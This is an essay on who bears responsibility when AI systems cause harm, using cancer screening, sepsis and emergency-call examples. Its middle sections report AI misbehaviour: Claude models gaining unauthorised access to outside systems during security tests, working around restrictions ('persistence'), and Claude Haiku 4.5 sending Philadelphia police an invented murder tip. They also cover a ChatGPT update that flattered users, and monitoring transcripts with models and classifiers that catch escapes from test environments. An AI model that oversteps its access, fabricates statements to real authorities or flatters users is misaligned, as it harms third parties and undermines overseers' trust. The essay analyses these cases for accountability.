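In 2012, the philosopher David Enoch argued that Williams's lorry driver isn't responsible for the child's death but ought to take responsibility for it, and does wrong if he refuses. These claims are consistent, just as you may have no obligation to drive a sick friend to hospital on Tuesday until you promise to, and yet have a duty to make the promise. Kiener explains in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) that Enoch thinks a person can take responsibility only for things in the "penumbra"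 of her agency, the area just outside what she is actually responsible for. For the driver, this includes the child's death, but it doesn't include the movements of the planets, which nobody can take responsibility for.

Trystan Goetze applies a similar idea to computing and calls the connection moral entanglement. If a small child breaks a neighbour's window, her parents normally apologise and offer to pay, even if they were supervising her properly. Goetze argues that people who design an AI system are entangled with what it does in a similar way, so they should take responsibility for harms they couldn't have foreseen.

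Entanglement explains why a developer shouldn't dismiss a missed tumour, but it doesn't settle how much each person must do about it. An engineer who wrote a few lines of code for loading images surely doesn't have to contact every patient whose cancer the network misses. It makes much more sense to expect this of the company, which chose to sell the network and has the money and the records.

### Taking responsibility by saying so

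Kiener asks whether people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are, as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it. He assumes for the sake of argument that some AI systems create responsibility gaps. In 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed filling such gaps with a "blank check", in which a military commander agrees in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command.

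Kiener replies that if the commander took proper care, it makes no sense to blame her, and a declaration can't change that, just as people don't come to deserve hatred by announcing that they do. If she was careless, she deserves blame whether or not she declared anything.

Criminal law sometimes punishes people who are not at fault, so perhaps the commander could volunteer to be punished on that basis. But offences that don't require fault are usually minor and carry little stigma, whereas she might be punished for the killing of people who had surrendered. She would have more control if she could decide in each case whether to accept punishment, but then she could refuse, and the responsibility gap would remain.

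Kiener proposes that people can make themselves answerable. A radiologist who says "I'll answer for this" owes the patient an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to prevent the harm from happening again. He models this on David Owens's theory of promises, which holds that people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. If you promise to help me move house, I can decide whether to release you from the promise. Similarly, a patient who can demand an explanation, or waive it, has some say in what happens after the harm.

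Kiener argues that a patient's need for an explanation, even a strong one, doesn't make the declaration redundant by creating the duty itself. Your neighbour may very much want you to be obliged to paint his house, but this doesn't oblige you. Kiener grants that a strong need can sometimes give others a duty to help, but it can't make an apology fitting, because apologising for something means accepting responsibility for it.

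Only people involved in developing or using the system can take responsibility in this way. If a stranger claimed responsibility for the missed tumour, the patient might reasonably feel insulted. Kiener thinks the declaration is worth more the closer a person was to the harm and the more important her contribution. He also thinks refusing can be wrong if the harm is severe and nobody else can take responsibility.

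Because there may be no volunteers, Kiener suggests making answerability a condition of certain jobs. The hospital could require its head of radiology to answer to every patient whose cancer the network misses. That is much fairer than requiring a commander to accept punishment in advance.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the people who contributed to a harm are often answerable already. If so, the declaration mainly helps the patient know which of them to contact, which is still useful when the alternative is writing to six departments and two companies.

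### Is it only public relations?

An insincere promise to take responsibility still binds the person who makes it, though the words can seem empty because chief executives often announce that they take full responsibility and then carry on as before. If the hospital promises to answer for the network's misses only because its press office advised it to, patients can still hold it to that promise, provided it is definite. The promise must commit the hospital to something specific, such as "Our head of radiology will meet you within two weeks and give you the records," rather than "We take this very seriously."

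A greater danger is that a declaration of responsibility replaces an inquiry. If a blameless director takes responsibility on everyone's behalf, the staff may consider the matter closed, and nobody will find out about the manager who never opened the test report. The director should therefore promise the patient an answer without suggesting that she already knows who was at fault.

### Before release

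Responsible developers do much of their work before any harm occurs. They have to decide whether to build the model at all by comparing it with alternatives, such as a readable scorecard or radiologists working alone. They fail at this step when nobody makes the decision, for example because a team has already spent two years on the product and discusses only the launch date.

The developer should also write down which scanners and patients it has tested the network on and how hospitals may use it. Such limits often fail because they are vague. A notice that the network "supports clinical judgement" wouldn't stop a hospital from letting it clear scans that no radiologist reads, but an explicit ban on that use might.

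Testing fails when developers check their own work on convenient data. The American company Epic sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, raised alarms for 18% of all patients, and was much less accurate overall than Epic had reported. A hospital could have learned this without putting anyone at risk by testing the model on its own past patients before switching it on.

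Finally, somebody with the authority to stop the release has to sign off on it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. A few expert testers had said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but its scores were good and users in a trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead, a decision it later called wrong. The episode suggests that whoever signs should have to record any such warning and explain why it doesn't justify a delay. If the release goes badly, the company will then know whether that person ignored a warning or never received it.

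### In use

Developers and deployers need records good enough to reconstruct what happened. For each scan, the hospital should keep the image, the network's version and score, the threshold at the time, and who looked at the scan and what they decided. If the hospital keeps only the final report, it can't tell a tumour that the network missed from one that the network flagged and a radiologist dismissed. For an AI agent, the records should include its instructions and every action it took.

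Good records can help developers discover a harm long after it happened, and preparing those records for an outsider can expose what a developer's own search missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of such tests. The agent missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That set contained the fourth case, from January.

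Records don't help if nobody examines them, and there may be far too many for people to read. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person reading one of those a minute would need about 77 working years. Companies therefore have little choice but to use models to check models, so it is important to test the checker, for example by planting known incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

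The hospital must also be able to stop using the network. If it has let its radiologists go, it may be unable to act on the limits it set in advance, even if they were sensible. At five minutes a scan, reading all 10,000 scans without the network takes about 16 hours a week, so the hospital should know who would do that work. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because it still had the previous version. That limited how long people received bad advice, but it didn't help those who had already acted on it.

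### After a harm

Suppose the hospital discovers that the network cleared a scan in which a tumour was visible.

| What the patient is owed | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | She hears about the miss from a journalist, or too late to change her treatment. |
| An explanation | A letter mentions "a technical issue" and nothing else. |
| An apology | The hospital is sorry "if" she was distressed. |
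| Compensation, where it is due | The hospital pays only if she agrees never to discuss the case. |
| Change | The hospital writes a new rule and never checks whether anyone follows it. |

The best evidence on these steps comes from ordinary medicine. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors, explaining them, and offering compensation when its care had fallen short. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen by about a third and lawsuits by about two-thirds. Some of the decline may have had other causes, since claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan.

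Apologies alone seem to do less. Many American states passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, hoping that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found in 2019 that these laws didn't reduce lawsuits, and that non-surgeons became more likely to be sued. Perhaps an apology tells a patient that something went wrong without giving her what she needs next. Both studies measure lawsuits, though, and a doctor can owe a patient an explanation even if it makes her more likely to sue.

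There is also some evidence that changes made after a single death can save other people. In 2012 a New York hospital sent home Rory Staunton, a 12-year-old boy who died of sepsis soon afterwards. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) note in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* that the hospital then introduced new checks before discharging patients, which they think it owed to the boy and his family as well as to future patients. The state also required every hospital to have a procedure for recognising and treating sepsis. Jeremy Kahn and colleagues found in 2019 that the death rate among adults with sepsis then fell about three percentage points more in New York than in comparable states.

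### When several firms are involved

Suppose the developer of the lung cancer network adapted a general image model from another company. That company knows how it trained the base model but has never seen the hospital's scans. The developer knows how the network performed in tests, and the hospital knows its patients and scanners. If a patient is harmed, each of the three can say another was better placed to prevent it.

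The firms can avoid much of this by agreeing beforehand who keeps which records, who may switch the network off and how quickly each must report a fault to the next. If an update to the base model makes faint tumours harder to detect, and each company takes a week to pass the news on, the hospital will hear after two weeks. By then the network will have cleared about 340 more scans. The base model's maker should announce updates in advance and keep the old version available for a while, so that the developer can retest its product before switching.

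Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports a real example from security testing, in which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The same partner built the tests in all four cases that Anthropic describes, and the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Either firm could have found the mistake by trying to open a public web page from inside the test environment. Anthropic ran its own models in those tests, so, like a hospital, it can't leave all the responsibility to its supplier.

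Lang and colleagues propose a way to divide responsibility for errors that are nobody's fault. In their example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant. A network with a better record than his is confident that it is benign, so he doesn't recommend a biopsy, and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues think this case leaves four gaps in responsibility, which the people involved should volunteer to fill.

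| Gap | What is needed | Who should take it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Working out where the network will go wrong and guarding against it | The programmers and their company |
| Corrective | Preventing the same error in future | The programmers and their company |
| Explanatory | Telling patients how the network reaches its results | The clinicians and the hospital |
| Retrospective accountability | Acknowledging the harm and making up for it | The clinicians and the hospital |

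Lang and colleagues call this shared responsibilisation. Each party takes on the tasks closest to its ordinary work, and no single person has to bear everything. They argue that it is fair to expect this of the parties because all of them chose to use a model whose errors nobody can explain, knowing that some errors would follow.

The division is sensible except that the hospital can't fill the explanatory gap by itself, because the developer knows far more about how the network behaves. The developer should at least give the hospital an explanation that a radiologist can understand and pass on.

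Their view of what happens if people refuse is less convincing. They borrow the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", in which someone must either do more than duty requires or do something wrong but not blameworthy. But if the hospital could easily explain what happened and knows that silence would be wrong, the patient seems entitled to blame it for staying silent. Kiener avoids this difficulty by treating taking responsibility as sometimes simply a duty.

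Lang and colleagues also suggest that people can take responsibility by saying "it was my fault". If Kiener is right that a declaration can't create fault, a careful radiologist who says this tells the patient something false. He could say instead that he relied on the network, that this delayed her treatment and that he will answer for it. Lang and colleagues consider the worry that such statements invite lawsuits, and reply that an accurate network should reduce medical errors overall, and therefore claims. This doesn't help the individual doctor who apologises and then gets sued. Michigan's experience is a better reply, because the health system made the offers and the doctors didn't have to act alone.

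They conclude that using such networks is permissible if people agree to fill the gaps. Most of the justification must still come from the network's accuracy. A sincere promise to apologise for mistakes wouldn't make it acceptable to use a network that misses more cancers than radiologists do.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running a test in which the model had to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model said it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

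The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*). Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers this and other incidents. Anthropic was the developer, deployer and user, so it could not blame another party.

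| Step | What Anthropic did | How well it did |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | Banned logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and "destructive" submissions, but not forms in general | Badly |
| Keep records | Kept logs that included the model's exact words | Well |
| Monitor | Found the tip after 72 days | Badly |
| Withdraw | Cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations | Well, once it knew |
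| Disclose | Told the police nine days after finding the tip and published a report two days later | Fairly well |
| Explain | Gave a cause that fits most of the incidents, but not this one | Partly |
| Change | Began to modify its training and check its monitoring | Too early to tell |

The first step was the weakest, because anyone who sends a model to random web pages with orders to complete tasks can foresee that it will fill in some forms that real people read. Anthropic could have banned all submissions or used saved copies of the pages. It also left the word "destructive" vague in its instructions, though the model arguably broke them anyway, since a false murder tip is destructive if anyone believes it. Nobody intended the tip, but Anthropic was careless in designing the test, so it was taking responsibility for its own mistake.

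Anthropic says that the incidents it has identified had "minimal real-world impact". That seems true of the tip, but largely by luck, because the police website's own spam filter stopped it. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted time in the search for a killer or cast suspicion on someone who happened to live on that street. We should judge the test by what it risked, just as we would judge a driver who ran a red light and hit nobody.

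The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Nearly 90% of the 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, so the failure was mostly one of monitoring rather than candour. The remaining nine days were longer than it should take to phone a police department about a false tip, but not long enough to suggest concealment. By 9 September the company had published the results of its scan of 481 million transcripts. It had found no further cases as serious as the four break-ins, but a search for break-ins can easily miss a polite message in a web form.

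Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of the incidents as forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. But nothing blocked Claude from completing its task on the police website. It seems to have treated a page about a real murder as material for an exercise, which is a different fault and may need a different remedy.

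After the security incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an action and alerts a person when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). The classifier is a good safeguard against another break-in, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the tip, because this test was supposed to use the internet. Cutting off live web access would have stopped it, but Anthropic plans to lift that restriction once it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That confirmation will be more credible if someone outside the company can check it.

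Anthropic published the incidents without naming the organisations involved, partly at their request, and says it notified every government agency concerned. It deserves credit for publishing embarrassing incidents that did little harm, since hardly anyone would have found out otherwise. The murder victim's family may also have a claim to hear from the company, perhaps through the police.

### What an individual engineer owes

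A company can take responsibility only through what its people do. Suppose an engineer at the lung cancer company notices before the release that the network does badly on grainy scans. She didn't choose the training data and can't stop the release, but she controls what she writes down and whom she tells. She should report the problem in writing to somebody who can act on it, and refuse to sign any statement that the tests covered old scanners if they didn't.

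If the company ignores her, she has to decide whether to go outside it. The philosopher Richard De George, writing about engineers at the carmaker Ford, argued that an engineer may do so if the product threatens serious harm to the public and she has told her superiors and tried every channel inside the company. It becomes a duty only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial person and good reason to think speaking out will prevent the harm. These conditions protect companies from rash accusations and engineers from pointless sacrifice. But trying every internal channel may take months, and patients would be having scans in the meantime. She could reasonably skip the slower channels if the release is next week.

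In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI showed how hard it can be to say whether an employee has gone too far. The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found the researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It calls what they did a breach of trust but hasn't described it more precisely.

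The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) adds that the researchers warned in their letter, published on 8 October, that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to.

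Both accounts may be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. To judge the dismissals, an outsider would need to see the policies, the messages the researchers sent, the terms METR was working under, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by people in other jobs. The public has seen none of this in enough detail to decide.

De George's conditions don't fit the METR part of the dispute well, because OpenAI had invited METR in. An employee who answers an invited investigator's questions isn't going behind the company's back, although she may have to keep some things confidential, such as other people's personal data or unfixed security flaws. She owes the investigator honest answers within those limits. If the limits prevent her from answering an important question, she should say so, because otherwise the investigator may take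 her silence to mean there is nothing to report.

The company has duties in return to the engineer with the grainy scans. Before an investigation starts, it should put in writing what employees may tell the investigator and name somebody who can settle doubtful cases within a day. If it later wants to dismiss someone over what they shared, people who don't report to the managers under investigation should review the decision. The engineer would then know whom she could safely tell about the scans.

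## How can several disciplines answer these questions together?

An engineer who notices that a cancer-screening network does badly on grainy scans can measure how many extra cancers it misses. She probably can't say whether the law requires her company to warn the hospital, or whether a radiologist checks those scans anyway, but a lawyer can answer the first question and a clinician the second. A philosopher can explain why "we didn't know" is a weak excuse for people who chose not to look. Patients who were treated a year late know how the delay harmed them.

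Specialists who work alone also make mistakes that someone from another field would catch. The philosopher Eva Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the AI Liability Directive, which never became law, among the laws the European Union has adopted. Even a single word can create problems between fields. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England advises people investigating patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because readers connect it with blame and liability, but an engineer would struggle to explain a missed tumour without it.

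### What the humanities add

Segessenmann and colleagues argue that technical assessment of deep learning isn't enough. Engineers get these networks to work partly by trial and error, and nobody has a full theory of why they work so well. This combination of success and incomplete understanding encourages people to see the technology as almost magical. Scholars in the humanities can examine the comparisons people then make between networks and humans. Neural networks began as a loose analogy with the brain, but people now treat technical definitions of intelligence as the standard for human beings.

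This matters if a salesman tells the hospital that the network "reads scans like a radiologist". A radiologist looking for cancer might also notice a broken rib, whereas the network only scores the scan for cancer. Segessenmann and colleagues also warn that people who claim to have "explained" a network often ignore the difference between the explanation they offer and the one somebody needs.

They also worry that if we think of ourselves as machines, we may lose our grounds for giving human beings a special status. This concern is more speculative, and it does little to help a hospital decide whether to buy a neural network.

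For Buddeberg, being responsible includes being able to justify your actions to everyone they affect. She concludes that we must work out together what responsible use of AI requires, because the people affected may raise objections that no expert has thought of. She draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that everybody who can take part in public discussion shares a responsibility to discover problems, discuss them and make sure that somebody is assigned to solve them. She also draws on Iris Marion Young, who argued in her work on sweatshops that people who contribute to an unjust system or benefit from it share responsibility for changing it, to a degree that depends on their power.

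Buddeberg applies this to the people who label training data, many of whom work in East Africa and South-East Asia on very short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence level. A hospital that held a discussion about its network would probably invite doctors and patients but not think of the contractor who labelled the scans. The contractor has a claim to be heard about her working conditions, and she may be the only person who knows that she had just a few seconds for each image.

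People can easily fail to act on a responsibility that everybody shares, so Apel's demand that somebody be given the task is important. Buddeberg also acknowledges that the largest AI companies increasingly control the platforms where public debate takes place, so a discussion that anyone may join can still be unfair. She explains who should be heard, but a hospital would still need a procedure for hearing them.

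### Z-Inspection

One such procedure is Z-Inspection, in development since 2018. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes its three phases.

1. **Set-up.** The organisers check for conflicts of interest, bring together a team from several fields and decide how much of the system's surroundings to examine.
2. **Assessment.** The team works out in detail how people use the system and what each of them wants from it. Members describe possible problems in their own words. They then sort the problems under the headings of guidelines that a European Commission expert group published in 2019, which contain four principles, such as fairness, and seven requirements, such as human oversight. Finally they check what the system's makers and owners claim about it against the evidence.
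3. **Resolution.** The team recommends changes and, if necessary, keeps monitoring the system.

It is sensible that the assessment doesn't start with the official headings, because members might then look only for problems that fit them. But without any headings, they might never finish. Zicari and colleagues say that their hardest task was to stop finding issues.

Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, presents the method to public administrations and includes representatives of users or affected people among the team's members.

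### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

Zicari and colleagues applied the method to software that listens to calls to Copenhagen's emergency number. When someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by about 10% for every minute without chest compressions. The caller is always a bystander, and the dispatcher has to recognise the problem from what the caller says. Dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of these cases. Fewer than 1% of calls concern a cardiac arrest, so each dispatcher gets only 10 to 20 such calls a year.

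A start-up trained a model on recordings of calls from 2014. The software transcribes the conversation and looks for telling patterns, such as a caller saying that the patient is unconscious and has blue lips. If it detects a possible cardiac arrest, it alerts the dispatcher, who may ignore the alert.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of the software that ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model flagged a call as a possible cardiac arrest, the trial randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The main results cover the 654 flagged calls that were cardiac arrests.

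| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised it | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Dispatcher missed it | 22 | 32 |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

The difference in recognition could easily be due to chance, but the trial doesn't prove that the alerts are useless. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it to detect an improvement of ten percentage points. Dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these cases without any alert, so an improvement that large was impossible. Based on the figures in the table, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about two points worse to seven points better.

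About 30 people took part in the assessment, including philosophers, lawyers, doctors, social scientists, engineers and patient representatives. They split into four groups that worked separately, so no single view would dominate. They excluded the start-up to avoid a conflict of interest and didn't sign a confidentiality agreement with it, which protected their independence but left them unable to examine the model. Still, they obtained anonymised data from the trial and confirmed its results.

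The team was less independent of the software's owner than of its maker. Blomberg, who led the project at the emergency service, and Christensen, who worked on the trial, also co-wrote the assessment. Zicari and colleagues call it a self-assessment conducted jointly with outside experts, but they also describe the team as independent.

They identified ten issues and nine tensions between values. The software missed more cardiac arrests when callers didn't speak Danish or had a strong dialect. Dispatchers had consented to the trial, but callers and patients hadn't. Nobody had certified the software as a medical device, and it was unclear whether the law required certification. An engineer, an ethicist or a lawyer working alone would probably not have found all of these problems.

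The hardest question was whether dispatchers should be free to ignore an alert. Zicari and colleagues point out that requiring them to follow every alert might save lives but would take away their control over the decision. They don't choose between the two, but the trial's figures can be used to estimate the trade-off. If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances, or about 28 for each extra case. Fewer than one in ten such patients survive, so each life saved might require several hundred extra ambulance journeys. That could still be worthwhile, depending on how much longer other patients would wait, which the trial didn't measure.

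Zicari and colleagues are less convincing when they classify eight of the nine tensions as "true dilemmas", meaning that any AI system given this task would face them. One of the eight is fairness against accuracy, but they also recommend training the model on a wider range of callers, which could make it both fairer and more accurate. Calling this tension a true dilemma makes a fault that somebody could fix look unavoidable.

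They made five preliminary recommendations to the emergency service:

- show dispatchers which words or sounds led to an alert
- train the model on more varied calls, or tell dispatchers when not to rely on it
- involve patients and callers in redesigning the system
- study how the dispatchers' questions affect the model's accuracy
- ask the authorities whether the software needs certification.

The advice about certification is easy to follow and clearly right. The case for explaining the alerts is weaker, because it depends on the assumption that dispatchers ignored alerts because they couldn't understand them. The trial didn't measure trust, and more than four in five alerts were false, so dispatchers may have ignored them for that reason alone. The emergency service could test whether explanations help by showing them with a random half of the alerts.

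### What juries of citizens prefer

Z-Inspection relies mainly on experts. A citizens' jury instead relies on members of the public, who hear evidence for several days, discuss it and then answer a policy question. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British juries that considered in February 2019 whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes them less accurate.

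The juries met in Manchester and Coventry. The organisers selected 18 members for each, to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. The jurors spent five days questioning experts and working in groups, and received £500 each. In four scenarios, they chose between three imaginary systems. One explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. Another was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation. The last, a deep learning system, was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The table shows the votes of all 36 jurors.

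| Scenario | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One juror compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. Jurors wanted more explanation in hiring because a rejected applicant could learn from it, and in criminal justice partly because they doubted the data were objective. Their votes support the view that opacity is a bigger problem in courts and recruitment than in medical screening.

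The exact numbers deserve less weight. In the hiring scenario, the Manchester jury gave each system six votes, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the partial explanation. Both juries had heard the same evidence, so a few persuasive members may have caused the difference. The witnesses also differed between scenarios. Jurors heard from a kidney patient and a support worker from a stroke charity, but in the hiring scenario they heard from recruitment staff, not rejected applicants. Someone like April might have persuaded more of them to insist on an explanation. Still, the survey experiments in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* also found that people put accuracy first.

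The jurors had to accept that better explanations mean lower accuracy, but van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model is sometimes just as accurate as a complex one. A hospital should therefore find out whether it has to choose between explanation and accuracy before asking anyone to make that choice.

In the medical scenarios, some jurors also asked who would be responsible if the most accurate system made a fatal mistake, a question they couldn't settle by voting.

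### Mapping responsibility for one missed cancer

Porter and colleagues replace the question "who is responsible?" with statements of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. They add a star to the outputs of an AI system to distinguish a network's "decision*" from a person's decision. For each pair of actor and occurrence, they ask in which sense the actor is responsible.

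They suggest starting with causes, then adding each actor's tasks and duties, and only then considering liability and moral responsibility. In their example, a crewless ship loses contact with its operator on shore. Salt has built up on its badly maintained cameras, its software fails to recognise another ship in time, and the collision kills several sailors. The operator isn't morally responsible for failing to steer, because the connection had been lost. But working through the diagram raises the question of whether the operator could have warned the other crew, and also draws attention to the owner, who should have kept the cameras clean.

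Porter and colleagues also ask whether each duty was reasonable, meaning clear, suited to the situation, achievable and compatible with the person's other duties. A duty to check every cleared scan isn't achievable for a radiologist with ten seconds per scan. *What's my role?* (2024) applies a similar analysis to software for predicting complications of diabetes. It warns that the operator of such a system can become a "liability sink", much like Elish's moral crumple zone.

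Suppose a patient has her scan on one of the hospital's old machines. The network clears it, nobody else looks at it, and a year later she learns she has lung cancer. An inquiry finds that an engineer had warned the developer about grainy scans, but the developer released the network without telling the hospital. A hospital manager had ended second readings of cleared scans without opening the test report.

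| Actor | Occurrence | Did it help to cause the delay? | Task or duty | Liable? | To blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Cleared the scan | Yes | A task, but no duty | No | No |
| Developer | Released the network despite the warning | Yes | To test it on old scanners and warn the hospital | Probably | Yes |
| Engineer | Reported the weakness in writing | No | To report it, which she did | No | No |
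| Manager | Ended second readings | Yes, if a second reader would have seen the tumour | To check that this was safe | The hospital probably is, as her employer | Yes, at least for taking the risk |
| Radiologist on duty | Didn't read the scan | Yes, if she would have seen the tumour | None, because the hospital had told her to skip cleared scans | Probably not | No |

People from several fields have to fill in this table. A lawyer can judge who is liable. The hospital could test whether a second reader would have seen the tumour by mixing the scan with 50 others and giving them to five radiologists who don't know which patient fell ill. If only one of them spots it, ending second readings probably made no difference to this patient, though the manager was still careless with everybody's safety. The patient might add a row that nobody else would have thought of, such as a receptionist telling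 her that she needn't worry about her cough after a clear result.

Porter and colleagues treat the duty to give reasons as part of moral responsibility, which they say requires control and knowledge. If Kiener is right about the lorry driver, then the hospital and the developer would owe the patient an answer even if every entry in the last column were "no".

Porter and colleagues say that responsibility for an AI system's outputs must trace back to people or institutions, unless we accept that it can disappear. But their own conditions allow for a case in which everyone took care and nobody is to blame. Mapping responsibility can reveal such a gap in blame but can't close it.

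### Who chooses, and who has to listen?

Whoever picks the participants and the evidence can influence the result before the discussion starts. In the British juries, 32 of 36 members were recruited through a job website, which people who weren't looking for work were unlikely to visit. Australia's first national jury on AI in healthcare did better by selecting households at random. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) assessed that jury on 77 points and found evidence that it had met 67.

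The jury's shortcomings are more worrying than the total suggests. Nobody told the jurors who had chosen their evidence, and the people who chose it hadn't publicly declared any conflicts of interest. Nearly a third of the jurors didn't feel they had enough time. Three of the four evaluators had also helped to run the jury, so they deserve credit for reporting these faults, but an outsider might have found more. To avoid these problems, a hospital could let a patients' organisation choose half of the witnesses, and could publish the names of whoever chose the rest.

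Advice may also have no effect. *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* describes democratic deliberation as a process in which citizens' reasons and opinions inform the policy that follows. In Australia, the officials in charge of the relevant policies hadn't committed to responding. Zicari and colleagues likewise admit they can't make an organisation follow their recommendations. The British juries were more likely to have an effect because the Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees information rights in the UK, helped pay for them and then used their findings in its guidance on explaining AI decisions.

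An organisation can even use such a process as cover for a decision it has already made. Copenhagen's emergency service began using its software in the autumn of 2020. The trial that found no significant benefit was published the following January. The assessment followed in July, before the team had finished checking the claims about the system. There is no sign that the service was seeking an endorsement, and it let outsiders publish awkward findings. But Zicari and colleagues promote their method partly to strengthen public trust, and a less honest organisation could pay for an assessment, ignore the advice and still advertise that it had been assessed.

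Starting the assessment earlier helps. The Trustworthy AI Lab describes a more recent project that used Z-Inspection during the early design of a tool to show which genes contribute most to a person's risk of disease. Zicari and colleagues conclude that independent experts should be able to assess a system before anyone uses it. A hospital could also promise in advance to publish a reply to every recommendation within three months, and to say which findings would stop the purchase. It could still reject the advice, but it would have to give its reasons.

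There is little evidence that any of these methods makes patients safer. Zicari and colleagues didn't measure whether more people survived, and the jury studies looked at preferences rather than results. There is also little research on the technology itself. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, includes only three studies on recognising cardiac arrests and starting the emergency response. Missed cancers are so rare that researchers would need a great many hospitals to compare those with and without an assessment. They could more easily count how many recommendations each hospital carried out and check whether the faults came back.

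Cost also limits how often anyone can hold a jury. Fees and expenses for the 36 British jurors came to £18,900, not including rooms, facilitators or witnesses. A hospital can't afford that for every model it buys. It could instead use a responsibility map, which a few people can draw up in an afternoon. The large questions about values could go to a national jury whose findings many hospitals can share.

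### Does assigning responsibility solve the moral problem?

The philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs doubts that talk of responsibility helps at all. As Rigley (2022) summarises his argument in *Responsibility assignment won’t solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*, to be responsible is to owe a justification for what one did. A machine can't give one, and no single person can justify everything that a large team produced. Heinrichs also rejects the idea that the team is responsible as a group, because its members are often connected only by having worked on the same machine. He recommends replacing the general word with narrower ones, such as "liability" and "blameworthiness". We could then say, for example, that a data scientist is accountable for a bias in the data but not for the whole output.

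This objection to mapping is weaker than it seems, because Porter and colleagues also separate the senses of the word and divide an event into parts. Heinrichs's argument against group responsibility is also weaker for a company or hospital, which can answer for its own policies, than for a loose collection of contributors.

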